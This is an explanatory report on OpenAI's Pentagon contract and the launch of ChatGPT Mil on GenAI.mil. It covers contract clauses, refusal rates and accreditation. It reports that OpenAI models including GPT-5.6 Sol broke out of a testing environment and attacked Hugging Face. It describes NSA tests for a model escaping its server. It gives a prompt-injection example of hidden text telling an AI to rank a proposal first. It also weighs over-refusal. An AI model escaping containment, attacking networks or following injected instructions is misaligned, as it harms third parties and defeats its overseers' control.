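The weapons clause bars OpenAI's model from directing a weapon only where existing rules require human control. If Pentagon policy allows a weapon to operate without human control, the clause does not forbid the model from directing it. The clause also requires any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous testing under a January 2023 Pentagon directive.

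OpenAI's main answer is that the agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself (an "edge" deployment). Relying on the cloud is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its communications, but less of one for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could in principle receive instructions from a distant server. A cloud model can also still help people choose targets, which the red line doesn't rule out.

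Jain warned that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract relies on. OpenAI replied that later changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today".

The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It gives an exact date for the weapons directive, which suggests that the parties meant to fix that version, but the date is in the sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue from this text that human control is required only when current policy requires it, though other clauses in the unpublished contract may settle the point.

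### How OpenAI would detect a breach

The strongest argument for OpenAI's agreement concerns the detection of misuse. Anthropic relied on contractual limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI says it will run its own "safety stack", the technical safeguards around its models, and will not supply versions without guardrails. The stack includes classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of requests or answers. OpenAI can update these and claims they will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

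Classifiers can detect suspicious text much more easily than they can establish its purpose or legality. For example, a classifier might flag a request to track a list of named Americans through their phone records. It would have more trouble with a request to merge two spreadsheets of addresses, since the request could be for a surveillance program or a mailing list. OpenAI has not published how often its classifiers miss violations, what happens after they flag one, or whether the Pentagon can overrule them.

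OpenAI also promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Under the amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, the engineers help government staff install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that direct operations. They might notice misuse, but their job is to make the product work for the customer. The safety researchers seem better placed to act as a check, though OpenAI hasn't explained what they can see.

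A section of the amendment headed "System Oversight" might answer many of these questions. The government redacted all of it.

If OpenAI found a breach, its stated remedy would be to terminate the contract. It also keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, so it might be able to use them to block particular requests. But Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

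OpenAI's greater control may also carry a legal risk. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic partly on the claim that it could interfere with a working model, which it could not do. OpenAI says it does control and update the safeguards around its models. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a future defense secretary could try to treat that control as a supply chain risk. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face pressure to accept the secretary's demands or suffer the same designation. OpenAI could then struggle to enforce its red lines in a serious disagreement.

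Critics asked to see the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, said that only its release could settle the doubts. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic that she was not obliged to share contract language. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the OpenAI deal's safety layer "safety theater". He had reason to think so as the head of the rival that had just lost the Pentagon's business, but he had also recently negotiated over the same issues.

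### Do these terms cover ChatGPT on GenAI.mil?

OpenAI says the February agreement is for "classified environments". ChatGPT Mil runs on the unclassified network, and officials say it is for office work rather than combat. It is unclear from the public record whether the same clauses also apply to ChatGPT Mil.

There is some reason to think the published clauses might also apply on GenAI.mil. The 27 February document amends OpenAI's existing agreement with the Pentagon, the 2025 prototype contract, and the clauses refer to "the AI System". They would cover ChatGPT Mil if it is part of that agreement and if the contract defines "the AI System" as everything OpenAI supplies under it. OpenAI has published neither the definition nor the contract that pays for ChatGPT Mil.

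Some individual terms are easier to judge:

- **All lawful uses** almost certainly applies. Hegseth's January memo requires such language in every contract for AI services, and OpenAI used the phrase when it announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil.
- **The three red lines** probably apply as company policy. The statement by OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans that its tools refuse uses that cross them did not single out classified networks. Whether the Pentagon has a contractual duty to respect them on GenAI.mil is unknown.
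- **Cloud-only deployment** describes how ChatGPT Mil works in practice, since OpenAI placed it in government cloud infrastructure.
- **OpenAI's monitoring** is the most doubtful. The company promised to keep GenAI.mil data isolated in the government's environment. This protects the data, but may also prevent OpenAI's staff from seeing how people use the product.
- **The exclusion of intelligence agencies** would be awkward to apply. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and GenAI.mil is for the whole department, so someone would have to keep NSA employees out of ChatGPT Mil.

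The launch announcements in August did not resolve these questions. Vincent covered the product's features, its security rating and the dispute that had kept Claude off the platform, but gave no terms of use specific to ChatGPT Mil. Users may therefore be wrong to assume that OpenAI is watching for breaches on GenAI.mil.

### The disputed clause on refusals

In September 2026, The Intercept published contract language calling for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer. It depends heavily on the requests, since a model that refuses almost no requests to edit memos may refuse many about explosives.

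A low refusal rate can be good or bad, depending on which requests the model refuses. Suppose military staff send a model 1,000 requests, 50 of them improper. A model that declines only those 50 has a refusal rate of 5 percent, but so does a model that answers them all and declines 50 legitimate requests. To judge a model, the Pentagon would need to measure separately how often it refuses legitimate requests and how often it answers improper ones.

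Too many refusals can stop useful work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A military chemical defense specialist could have the same problem when asking about nerve agents. Staff who get too many refusals may also turn to public tools, where they could expose sensitive data.

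A model that refuses too few requests might help someone carry out an unlawful order, build an illegal file on an American, or misuse a colleague's account. OpenAI also relies on refusals, as part of its safety stack, to enforce its red lines.

The clause appears in version P00003 of OpenAI's contract, which expanded the 2025 agreement. It covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with minimal refusal rates. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003. Nothing published establishes that ChatGPT Mil is one of these models.

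OpenAI denies accepting the language. Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. In its public records lawsuit, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in Michael's office, suggested that the document might be a draft but could not explain why it had been released. Days later, the lawyer said it was "not the final version" and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon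 spokesperson then said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

I find OpenAI's denial plausible. Evans made a specific claim that the final document could disprove, and government offices sometimes release the wrong papers. But the Pentagon's lawyer initially confirmed the text, and neither side gave The Intercept the correct version. The word "active" leaves open whether an earlier contract contained the phrase, although OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out its contents.

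OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon proposed the language, but what the Pentagon meant by it is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". Khlaaf may be right, but the Pentagon may instead have wanted fewer mistaken refusals of legitimate military work. For instance, the commercial ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strikes, and a military planner could have a lawful reason to ask. The phrase could describe either aim. A better contract would have set separate targets for answering permitted requests and refusing prohibited ones.

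### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

Other suppliers soon joined OpenAI on the classified networks. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers, including OpenAI. Anthropic was still excluded from Pentagon contracts at the time.

OpenAI had asked for the other companies to receive the same terms, but it is unclear whether they did. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it obtained about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the missing section is weak evidence of what they agreed to. Hegseth's January memo makes it likely that all eight companies accepted some form of the "any lawful use" clause.

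The May agreements also weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. Its stated remedy for a breach is to leave, and after those agreements the Pentagon had seven other suppliers for the same networks.

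## What OpenAI said in June 2026

By mid-June 2026, four months after OpenAI and the Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, Gemini was still the only commercial model on the platform. On 16 June, at the Defense One Tech Summit in Arlington, Virginia, OpenAI's strategic delivery lead for cyber, Mohammed Husain, gave an idea of when ChatGPT would arrive.

Husain helps government and national security organizations evaluate and adopt AI, according to the summit's speaker list from Defense One (2026). He previously worked for Scale AI and for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites.

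### Going live "extremely soon"

Husain said he expected ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in "the coming weeks" and that OpenAI was excited to make a "broader announcement about that in early July", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*.

Taken literally, "early July" was the date of the announcement, and the launch could have come sooner. Defense One applied the phrase to the launch. On either reading, ChatGPT should have been on GenAI.mil by about early July, but it arrived on 31 August.

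The words "I think" made this a forecast rather than a commitment, and it came only from OpenAI. The panel's description included the question of how the CDAO, the Pentagon office working with OpenAI on the launch, was coordinating with industry, but the agenda from Defense One (2026) listed nobody from that office. Husain's fellow speakers came from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the contractor Peraton and Scale AI. Neither of the two news reports from the event included a comment from the Pentagon, which had to approve the product.

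### What the reporters added

Defense One and Nextgov/FCW also both wrote that the launch would open ChatGPT to over 3 million Pentagon personnel, with certification for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Impact Level 5 (IL5). They stated this in their own words, without attributing it to Husain.

The 3 million figure is the number of people who are allowed to use GenAI.mil. In February, OpenAI described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", although only about 1.1 million had logged in.

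Reports differed on whether ChatGPT already had its security certification. Defense One's wording could mean that ChatGPT was already certified or that it would be by launch. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*, wrote that the deployment "will support" IL5 work. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* described the launch as "pending certification", but also reported Husain as saying that ChatGPT would have the certification.

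The claim probably goes back to the Pentagon's description of the platform. When GenAI.mil was new, the Department of War wrote that "all tools on GenAI.mil are certified" for CUI and IL5. ChatGPT was not yet on the platform, so that statement did not cover it, and "pending" is the safer description of its status in June. By 31 August, Pentagon press releases indicated that ChatGPT had cleared IL5, Vincent reported.

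### "The latest model available"

Defense One's subheading called ChatGPT "the latest model available for sensitive but unclassified work on the platform". "Latest" meant that ChatGPT would be the newest addition to GenAI.mil, not that military staff would get OpenAI's newest model.

OpenAI can run ChatGPT on different models, and in the published remarks Husain does not say which one it would use on GenAI.mil. OpenAI's newest model on the day of the panel was GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). A limited preview of its successor began ten days after the panel, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

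Both news reports wrongly called "ChatGPT 5.4" OpenAI's latest model. The mistake may have started with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On 3 June, AWS (2026) announced GPT-5.4 for government customers and called it "OpenAI's most capable frontier model for professional work". Two days earlier, AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) had correctly described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's most capable model.

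### What federal agencies could already use

Federal agencies had been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025, as both news reports noted. By June 2026 they could get OpenAI's models through a discount deal or through Amazon's government cloud, but neither gave staff access through GenAI.mil.

The discount came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each participating agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for businesses, for a year for $1. A GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the previous government price was $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. The deal included training and, for 60 days, unlimited use of advanced models. In *Providing ChatGPT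 to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the agencies' data.

The offer covered the executive branch, including the Pentagon, but it set a price for a commercial product and did not approve that product for military data. Neither GSA nor OpenAI claimed an Impact Level for ChatGPT Enterprise when they announced the deal. The Pentagon bars CUI from commercial models, so an office that bought ChatGPT Enterprise for a dollar would still have needed another tool for a supply plan marked as CUI.

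Amazon's service is called Bedrock, and software developers use it to build applications on models from several companies. AWS also offers Bedrock in GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for government agencies and regulated industries. OpenAI's models arrived there in stages during 2026:

- **29 April:** AWS added two open-weight models, which OpenAI lets other organizations download and run, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).
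- **3 June:** AWS added GPT-5.4 in one of GovCloud's two regions.
- **25 June:** OpenAI's models on Bedrock in GovCloud received approval for IL4 and IL5, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).
- **24 August:** AWS added Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 series, in both regions, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

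Husain described the arrival of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on Bedrock as a step toward wider use of more capable models. Agencies that needed GovCloud could not yet use all of them. In early June, GPT-5.5 was available only in a commercial region in Ohio, according to InfoQ (2026).

The Bedrock approval is not evidence that ChatGPT was ready for GenAI.mil in June. It came nine days after Husain spoke and covered the models within Bedrock, not the ChatGPT application. Bedrock supplies a model to developers, who then have to build something for staff to use. After 25 June, a Pentagon software team could have built its own tool for CUI on GPT-5.4, but a clerk who logged in to GenAI.mil would still have found only Gemini.

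### Token efficiency

Husain also talked about the cost of running AI. AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a unit of text such as a word or part of one, and count both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Husain said that "the most valuable work" would take more tokens, and he expected customers to talk more about "token efficiency", by which he meant the cost of each completed task more than the speed of processing.

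The price per token is a poor guide to this cost, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they fail. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine these factors in a simple formula:

*expected cost of a correct answer = average cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds*

The following example is invented. Two models attempt the same task, and for simplicity each has a single price for all tokens.

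| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $12 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 80% |
| Average attempts needed | 2 | 1.25 |
| **Average cost per completed task** | **$2.00** | **$1.50** |

Model B costs more than twice as much per token and slightly more per attempt, but a completed task costs 25 percent less.

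The calculation assumes that the user retries until an attempt succeeds, and that attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time. Model A then succeeds on the first attempt half the time, on the second a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of two attempts. Real failures are often not independent. If a model can't do a task, retrying only increases the cost.

The example also leaves out the cost of checking for failures. A programmer can often run an automatic test, but a logistics officer has to read the draft plan. If each check takes $10 of staff time, also an invented figure, a completed task costs $22 with Model A and $14 with Model B. Almost all of the difference comes from Model B's reliability. Including the cost of checking is probably more realistic for the Pentagon's office work than counting tokens alone.

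OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer Husain's measure. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much, and OpenAI defended the price by calling the model "much more token efficient". If both models succeed equally often and read and write in the same proportions, GPT-5.5 is cheaper per completed task only if it uses less than half as many tokens. A higher success rate raises that threshold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, OpenAI reported scores of 82.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 75.1 percent for GPT-5.4. If those were the chances of success on a given task, GPT-5.5 would break even at about 55 percent of GPT-5.4's tokens. Cost per completed task is still the right measure for buyers, but they should test it on their own work.

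Research on coding agents fits Husain's claim that more valuable work takes more tokens, at least if agents do the more valuable work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as models that only chatted or reasoned about code.

But spending more tokens on the same problem did not reliably improve the result. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The eight models generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved. A buyer who counts only successful runs will therefore underestimate the cost. The study tested programming tasks on models that OpenAI and its rivals have since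 replaced, so its figures may not apply to drafting memos with ChatGPT Mil.

Under the $1 deal, a civilian agency paid the same however many tokens its staff used. GSA then negotiated a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, expected to start on 1 October 2026, that gives agencies half off token-based prices and requires no minimum spending. Failed attempts would then add to an agency's bill, which may be hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use before starting a task, every model's estimate was too low.

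## The missed July date and the security approval before launch

ChatGPT did not launch on GenAI.mil in early July. It went live on Monday 31 August, 76 days after Mohammed Husain of OpenAI forecast its arrival. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have publicly explained the delay.

### From 16 June to 31 August

On 30 June, two weeks after Husain spoke, CDAO head Cameron Stanley told an Amazon Web Services (AWS) conference in Washington that the Pentagon was looking forward to "getting new models on to GenAI.mil", according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. His quoted remarks were much vaguer than Husain's, with no date and no mention of ChatGPT. Husain's "early July" had already begun when Kelley (2026) reported the speech on 2 July, in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

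Edwards overstated what was available on GenAI.mil. The article listed OpenAI among the companies whose products the platform already hosted at Impact Levels 6 and 7, probably a confusion with the May agreements for classified networks. It also described xAI's model as already added, but on the morning of 31 August Nextgov reported that nobody had yet announced its deployment.

Civilian agencies got OpenAI's newer models during the wait. The company released its GPT-5.6 series to the public on 9 July and to federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise a day later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). By late July, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could use several of the new models. The same article, published on 4 August, reports that a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a testing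 environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article does not mention GenAI.mil.

On 31 August the Pentagon announced ChatGPT Mil and Grok in separate releases. The Department of War's announcement called ChatGPT's arrival the "adoption phase" of a partnership that began in 2025, and did not mention the July date. Pentagon and OpenAI officials also spoke to reporters anonymously that day. One told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". Nextgov mentioned the "early July" forecast but gave no reason for the delay.

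### What could explain the delay

OpenAI may have missed the July date because security testing, connecting to the military network or planning the launch took longer than it expected. Testing is the most obvious possibility, since Nextgov reported that the launch followed "months" of it. But the length of the testing doesn't by itself explain why the forecast was wrong. Work on the military version had begun in February, and OpenAI presumably allowed for testing when it gave the date in June.

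Grok's delay is weak evidence that the cause was on the Pentagon's side. The Pentagon had aimed to deploy Grok in early 2026, so Grok was even later than ChatGPT, and the two products arrived on the same day. The two unrelated companies may both have been waiting for the same reviewers, or the Pentagon may have held one finished product until the other was ready. No official has said that either happened.

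The attack on Hugging Face would have given the Pentagon a good reason to check OpenAI's product again, but there is some evidence against this explanation. Nextgov/FCW named only GPT-5.6 Sol as a model involved in the attack, whereas ChatGPT Mil launched with a version of GPT-5.4. The Department of Health and Human Services also received GPT-5.6 in late July, which probably would not have happened if the attack had stopped government deployments in general.

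OpenAI was also probably not waiting for a better model, because it chose GPT-5.4 even though the public had been able to use its successor, GPT-5.5, since April.

The forecast may also have just been optimistic, with nothing in particular going wrong. OpenAI could finish its own engineering but needed someone else to approve the result, and the Pentagon had not published a deadline.

### How the Pentagon approves a cloud service

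A commercial AI product needs two approvals before military staff can use it for controlled unclassified information (CUI). DISA, which runs the Pentagon's networks, first grants a provisional authorization if it decides the service is secure enough to host military data. The office that wants to use the service then issues an authority to operate if it decides the service is secure enough for the office's own users and data.

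DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) sets out the usual order of events:

1. A Pentagon office sponsors the service by asking DISA to assess it. The sponsor also has to lend at least two analysts to the review. For ChatGPT Mil the sponsor was probably the CDAO, though the public announcements don't identify one.
2. The company submits a security plan, a plan for testing it and a description of the system's architecture. DISA checks that these are complete before it holds a kick-off meeting.
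3. An independent assessor tests the service. The assessor's report includes the results for each security control, the raw scan data and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?*
4. A joint team led by DISA checks the assessor's evidence. Meanwhile the company fixes problems, has the fixes retested, revises its documents and answers the team's comments. A running list records the weaknesses that remain and the plan for dealing with them.
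5. DISA drafts a recommendation, a Pentagon security working group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides. A provisional authorization has an expiry date and can carry conditions.
6. The office that will use the service reviews the same evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It can demand more tests or impose restrictions of its own.
7. DISA approves the connection to the military network and switches it on.

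The steps can overlap. DISA can issue an interim authority to test, which lets the company and the sponsor start connecting the service before the final decision.

The fourth step looks like the hardest to schedule. Its length depends on how many problems the assessor finds and how quickly the company can fix them, and a fix can require a new round of testing and documents. The sponsor also affects the timing, since DISA warns that analysts with little experience of the Pentagon's risk rules will prolong the review. Someone at OpenAI who gave a date in June might have known how the engineering was going without knowing how many comments the reviewers would send back.

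Estimates of how long approval takes vary widely. DISA once estimated that its cloud assessment took about three months, according to an old ExecutiveGov report. In his June speech, Stanley said that getting an authority to operate can take up to two years, by which time the software or AI model may be out of date. The two figures probably measure different things, since the first covers only DISA's assessment and the second covers the longer process of getting a military system approved. Work on ChatGPT Mil took nearly seven months from the February announcement to the launch, including the engineering. That isn't especially slow by these standards, so the main question is why OpenAI expected to finish in July.

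Stanley wants to shorten the process with AI. The Pentagon is trying out agents that do some of the compliance work because, he said, people now have to "type out massive pages of documents every time". This could help with the second step and parts of the fourth, but would help less with the penetration test or with deciding how much risk to accept. Using a language model to write the evidence officials rely on to approve a language model also carries some risk, unless people check that evidence against the system itself.

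Nobody has published the dates on which ChatGPT Mil received its provisional authorization and its authority to operate. DISA keeps a catalog of authorized services, but viewing it requires a common access card. The dates would help explain the delay, since an authorization in early July would suggest that the Pentagon held back an approved product, while one in late August would suggest that the review ran late.

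### Reusing an earlier approval

DISA encourages reviewers to reuse a company's evidence from the government-wide FedRAMP program and assess only the Pentagon's additional requirements.

OpenAI had some evidence of security to offer, since ChatGPT Enterprise received FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level in April 2026. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to agencies in that environment. Civilian agencies may use a service at this level for CUI, so a health official could have put a sensitive document into GPT-5.6 in late July.

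The Pentagon requires more than the April approval covered, because Impact Level 5 (IL5) builds on FedRAMP's stricter High standard. The April approval could have supplied some of the evidence needed for IL5, but not all of it. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said whether ChatGPT Mil relied on that approval.

A provisional authorization applies to a particular service, not to the company that provides it, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*. ChatGPT Mil may run on Amazon's government cloud, where OpenAI's models gained IL5 approval in June, but the ChatGPT application would still have needed its own review.

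### Separating the military version

Keeping the military version separate from the public ChatGPT involves using different servers. For services at Impact Levels 4 and 5, DISA also controls which route data takes, how users identify themselves and how the company's staff run the system.

Under these rules, a request from a logistics officer's computer travels over the military's unclassified network to a guarded gateway, which DISA calls a boundary cloud access point, and from there to the company's cloud. DISA's presentation lists gateways in Virginia, California, Texas and Illinois. The provider must pay for the link between its cloud and the gateways. Its service must use military internet addresses and accept the digital certificates that the Pentagon issues to its users. On GenAI.mil, a green banner at the top of the page reminds users what they may share, according to the Air Force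 Life Cycle Management Center's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*.

DISA also examines the "management plane", the tools a provider's administrators use to start, update and repair the service. If an engineer could administer the military system from the company's ordinary office network, an attacker who stole the engineer's password might reach the system without passing through the Pentagon's gateway. Reviewers therefore check how the management tools connect to the rest of the company and which employees can use them.

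Because of this separation, military users don't automatically receive each new model on the day OpenAI releases it, as they would on the public site. Vincent reported that GPT-5.6 Terra would reach ChatGPT Mil "soon", nearly two months after its public release. DISA has a change-control process for services it has already approved, but it's unclear how much new testing a change of model requires.

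### Testing by DISA and the National Security Agency

A former defense official who had helped test models for GenAI.mil told Nextgov that the work was "arduous." Besides finding enough computing power, the Pentagon has to keep track of users and their individual security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. Permissions are easy to underestimate. Two contractors may both have valid cards while only one has a lawful reason to see a particular set of files, so a chatbot that searches shared documents has to check what each user is allowed to see.

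The product also has to satisfy two agencies, the former official said. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out.

The second of these is unusual in a security review, because ordinary office software doesn't try to leave the server it runs on. But a language model that can run code or open network connections may use these abilities in ways its operators did not intend, especially when something blocks it from completing its task. The attack on Hugging Face began with a breach of this kind, so the NSA had a recent example involving the same company. A tester might give a model a task that it can complete only by reaching a forbidden server, then watch whether it tries to do so and whether the environment stops it.

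This description of the NSA's work rests on one anonymous former official, who was describing such tests in general and may not have worked on ChatGPT Mil. DISA's presentation on the authorization process does not mention the NSA, and its security guide mentions it only as an agency that helps DISA write security rules. The official also describes DISA's role differently from the formal process, in which the company supplies the service and DISA checks it. The official may have been describing the platform around the model, which the government does have to assemble. The account is plausible because the NSA is responsible for protecting national security systems, but it doesn't establish what the NSA tested on this product or what it found.

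The NSA's testing is also compatible with OpenAI's March 2026 statement that the agency would not use its services without a new agreement. That exclusion concerns intelligence agencies using the models for their own work, such as sorting through intercepted messages. An NSA specialist who attacks ChatGPT Mil to find its weaknesses is doing a security check for the Pentagon. It would be strange for OpenAI to have meant to exclude the people who test its product's defenses, even though testing requires sending prompts to the model, which a very literal reader could call use.

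### What the approval covers

IL5 accreditation gives users good reason to believe that the Pentagon has checked where their data is held, how the provider separates it from other customers' data, and who can reach it. DISA's guide for cloud providers also includes requirements for staff background investigations, the provider's own use of military data, reporting break-ins, and destroying data when a service ends.

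A service can receive a provisional authorization even if reviewers found weaknesses and the company is still working through its list of known problems. DISA calls the authorization "an acknowledgement of risk". Providers then have 30, 90 or 180 days to deal with new vulnerabilities, depending on how serious they are, and undergo an assessment every year.

Accreditation also doesn't show that the chatbot's answers are true, because DISA defines vulnerabilities in terms of security. Its guide sorts them into three grades, from those that would immediately cause a loss of "confidentiality, availability, or integrity" to those that only weaken the protections against one. Integrity here means that nobody has improperly altered the data. If a supply officer asks how long a type of battery keeps in storage and ChatGPT Mil invents a figure, every security control has still worked, since no outsider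 has read the question, the service has stayed online and the stored files are intact.

Malicious text in an uploaded file is harder to guard against. Language models process instructions and documents as one stream of text and can follow a sentence in a document as if it were a command, a weakness known as prompt injection. For example, a bidder could hide a line in white type in a proposal, telling any AI system to rank that proposal first. A contracting officer who uploads ten proposals and asks for a comparison may then get a biased result. The controls on location and access would not catch this, because the officer had permission to open the file and the file never left the government's cloud.

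The separate environment limits the damage that hidden instructions can do. A hidden instruction to send a document to an outside address will fail if the chatbot can't reach that address. The risk grows as a system becomes able to send messages or change records, because a hidden instruction could then do more than spoil an answer.

Testers may have tried such attacks on ChatGPT Mil, since a penetration test can include them, and OpenAI said in February that it had built safeguards into both the models and the platform. But the topics listed in DISA's guide do not include prompt injection or the accuracy of AI output, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published results for ChatGPT Mil on either. The IL5 label is therefore not a reason for a contracting officer to trust the comparison without reading the proposals.

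## What ChatGPT Mil offers

ChatGPT Mil gives Pentagon staff the basic functions of the public ChatGPT in an environment that accepts controlled unclassified information (CUI). When it launched on 31 August 2026, the Department of War described its core as "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs". In its release, the department said more features would follow "over time" but didn't name them or give dates.

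### The main features

Chat works as it does in the public product. The user types a request, the model writes an answer, and the user can ask for changes. Users can also attach files, so an officer could upload two versions of a policy and ask what changed.

Projects keep the files and conversations about one piece of work in the same place. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that projects suit jobs lasting months. Someone planning an annual exercise could return to it after a few weeks without uploading everything again.

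A custom GPT is a version of the chatbot that someone has set up for one kind of task. Its creator writes standing instructions and can attach reference documents, and colleagues can then use it without working out the instructions themselves. Making one doesn't involve training a new model. The existing model receives the creator's instructions before the user's request. The name is confusing because GPT, as the Air Force Personnel Center spelled it out in its article on the launch, stands for "generative pretrained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT.

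Vincent's source also mentioned an "Offline Search capability", which gives detailed citations and can be refreshed as new information emerges. OpenAI has not explained what it searches. The name suggests that it searches stored documents or web pages instead of the live internet. If so, its answers are only as recent as the last refresh, and it could miss a change made last week to a spending limit.

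None of these features is clearly an agent, which is a modest start for a partnership whose 2025 contract was meant to prototype agents. In the public product, creators can connect custom GPTs to outside services, but the Pentagon hasn't said whether the military version allows this.

### Which model it runs

The Pentagon's release doesn't name the model. The only public evidence comes from Vincent's anonymous source, who said ChatGPT Mil offered "5.4 Terra" at launch and would "soon" offer GPT-5.6 Terra.

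The first of those names is probably a mistake for GPT-5.4, which came out before OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna with the GPT-5.6 series in June 2026. It's less clear whether ChatGPT Mil ran the full GPT-5.4 or one of its smaller versions.

The source also called GPT-5.6 Terra "OpenAI's latest frontier model", which somewhat overstated its rank. Terra was in the newest series at the time, but it was the middle model. Sol was the most powerful and Luna the fastest, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price.

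Military users were therefore behind the public on launch day. Techzine reported that summer that paying users of the public ChatGPT had Sol and free users had Terra. Service members could use a newer model on a free personal account than on GenAI.mil, though not for CUI. Paying users also had Sol's "ultra" mode, which does more work on a task and can delegate parts of it. The gap probably matters little for shortening a memo, but more for a long analysis where an early mistake spoils the rest.

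Timing is a better explanation than cost for why the military started with the older model. AWS only added Terra and Luna to its government cloud a week before ChatGPT Mil launched. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Terra costs the same per token as GPT-5.4, according to Techzine. AWS did not add Sol, which would fit with the military being promised Terra. However, nobody has confirmed that ChatGPT Mil runs on Amazon's cloud.

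By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appeared to have announced that GPT-5.6 Terra or any of the promised features had reached ChatGPT Mil, though they may have added both without a press release. Google's models on the platform did change after launch. The Pentagon announced Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash in April (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*).

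### An example: the travel form

Vincent's source gave travel forms as an example of repetitive work that ChatGPT Mil can help with. The following case is invented and assumes that custom GPTs work as they do in the public product.

1. A travel clerk creates a custom GPT and uploads the travel rules and a blank claim form. The clerk's instructions tell it to ask for missing details, show its arithmetic and cite the rule behind each amount.
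2. A captain who has just returned from a four-day trip opens the GPT, uploads a hotel receipt and describes the journey.
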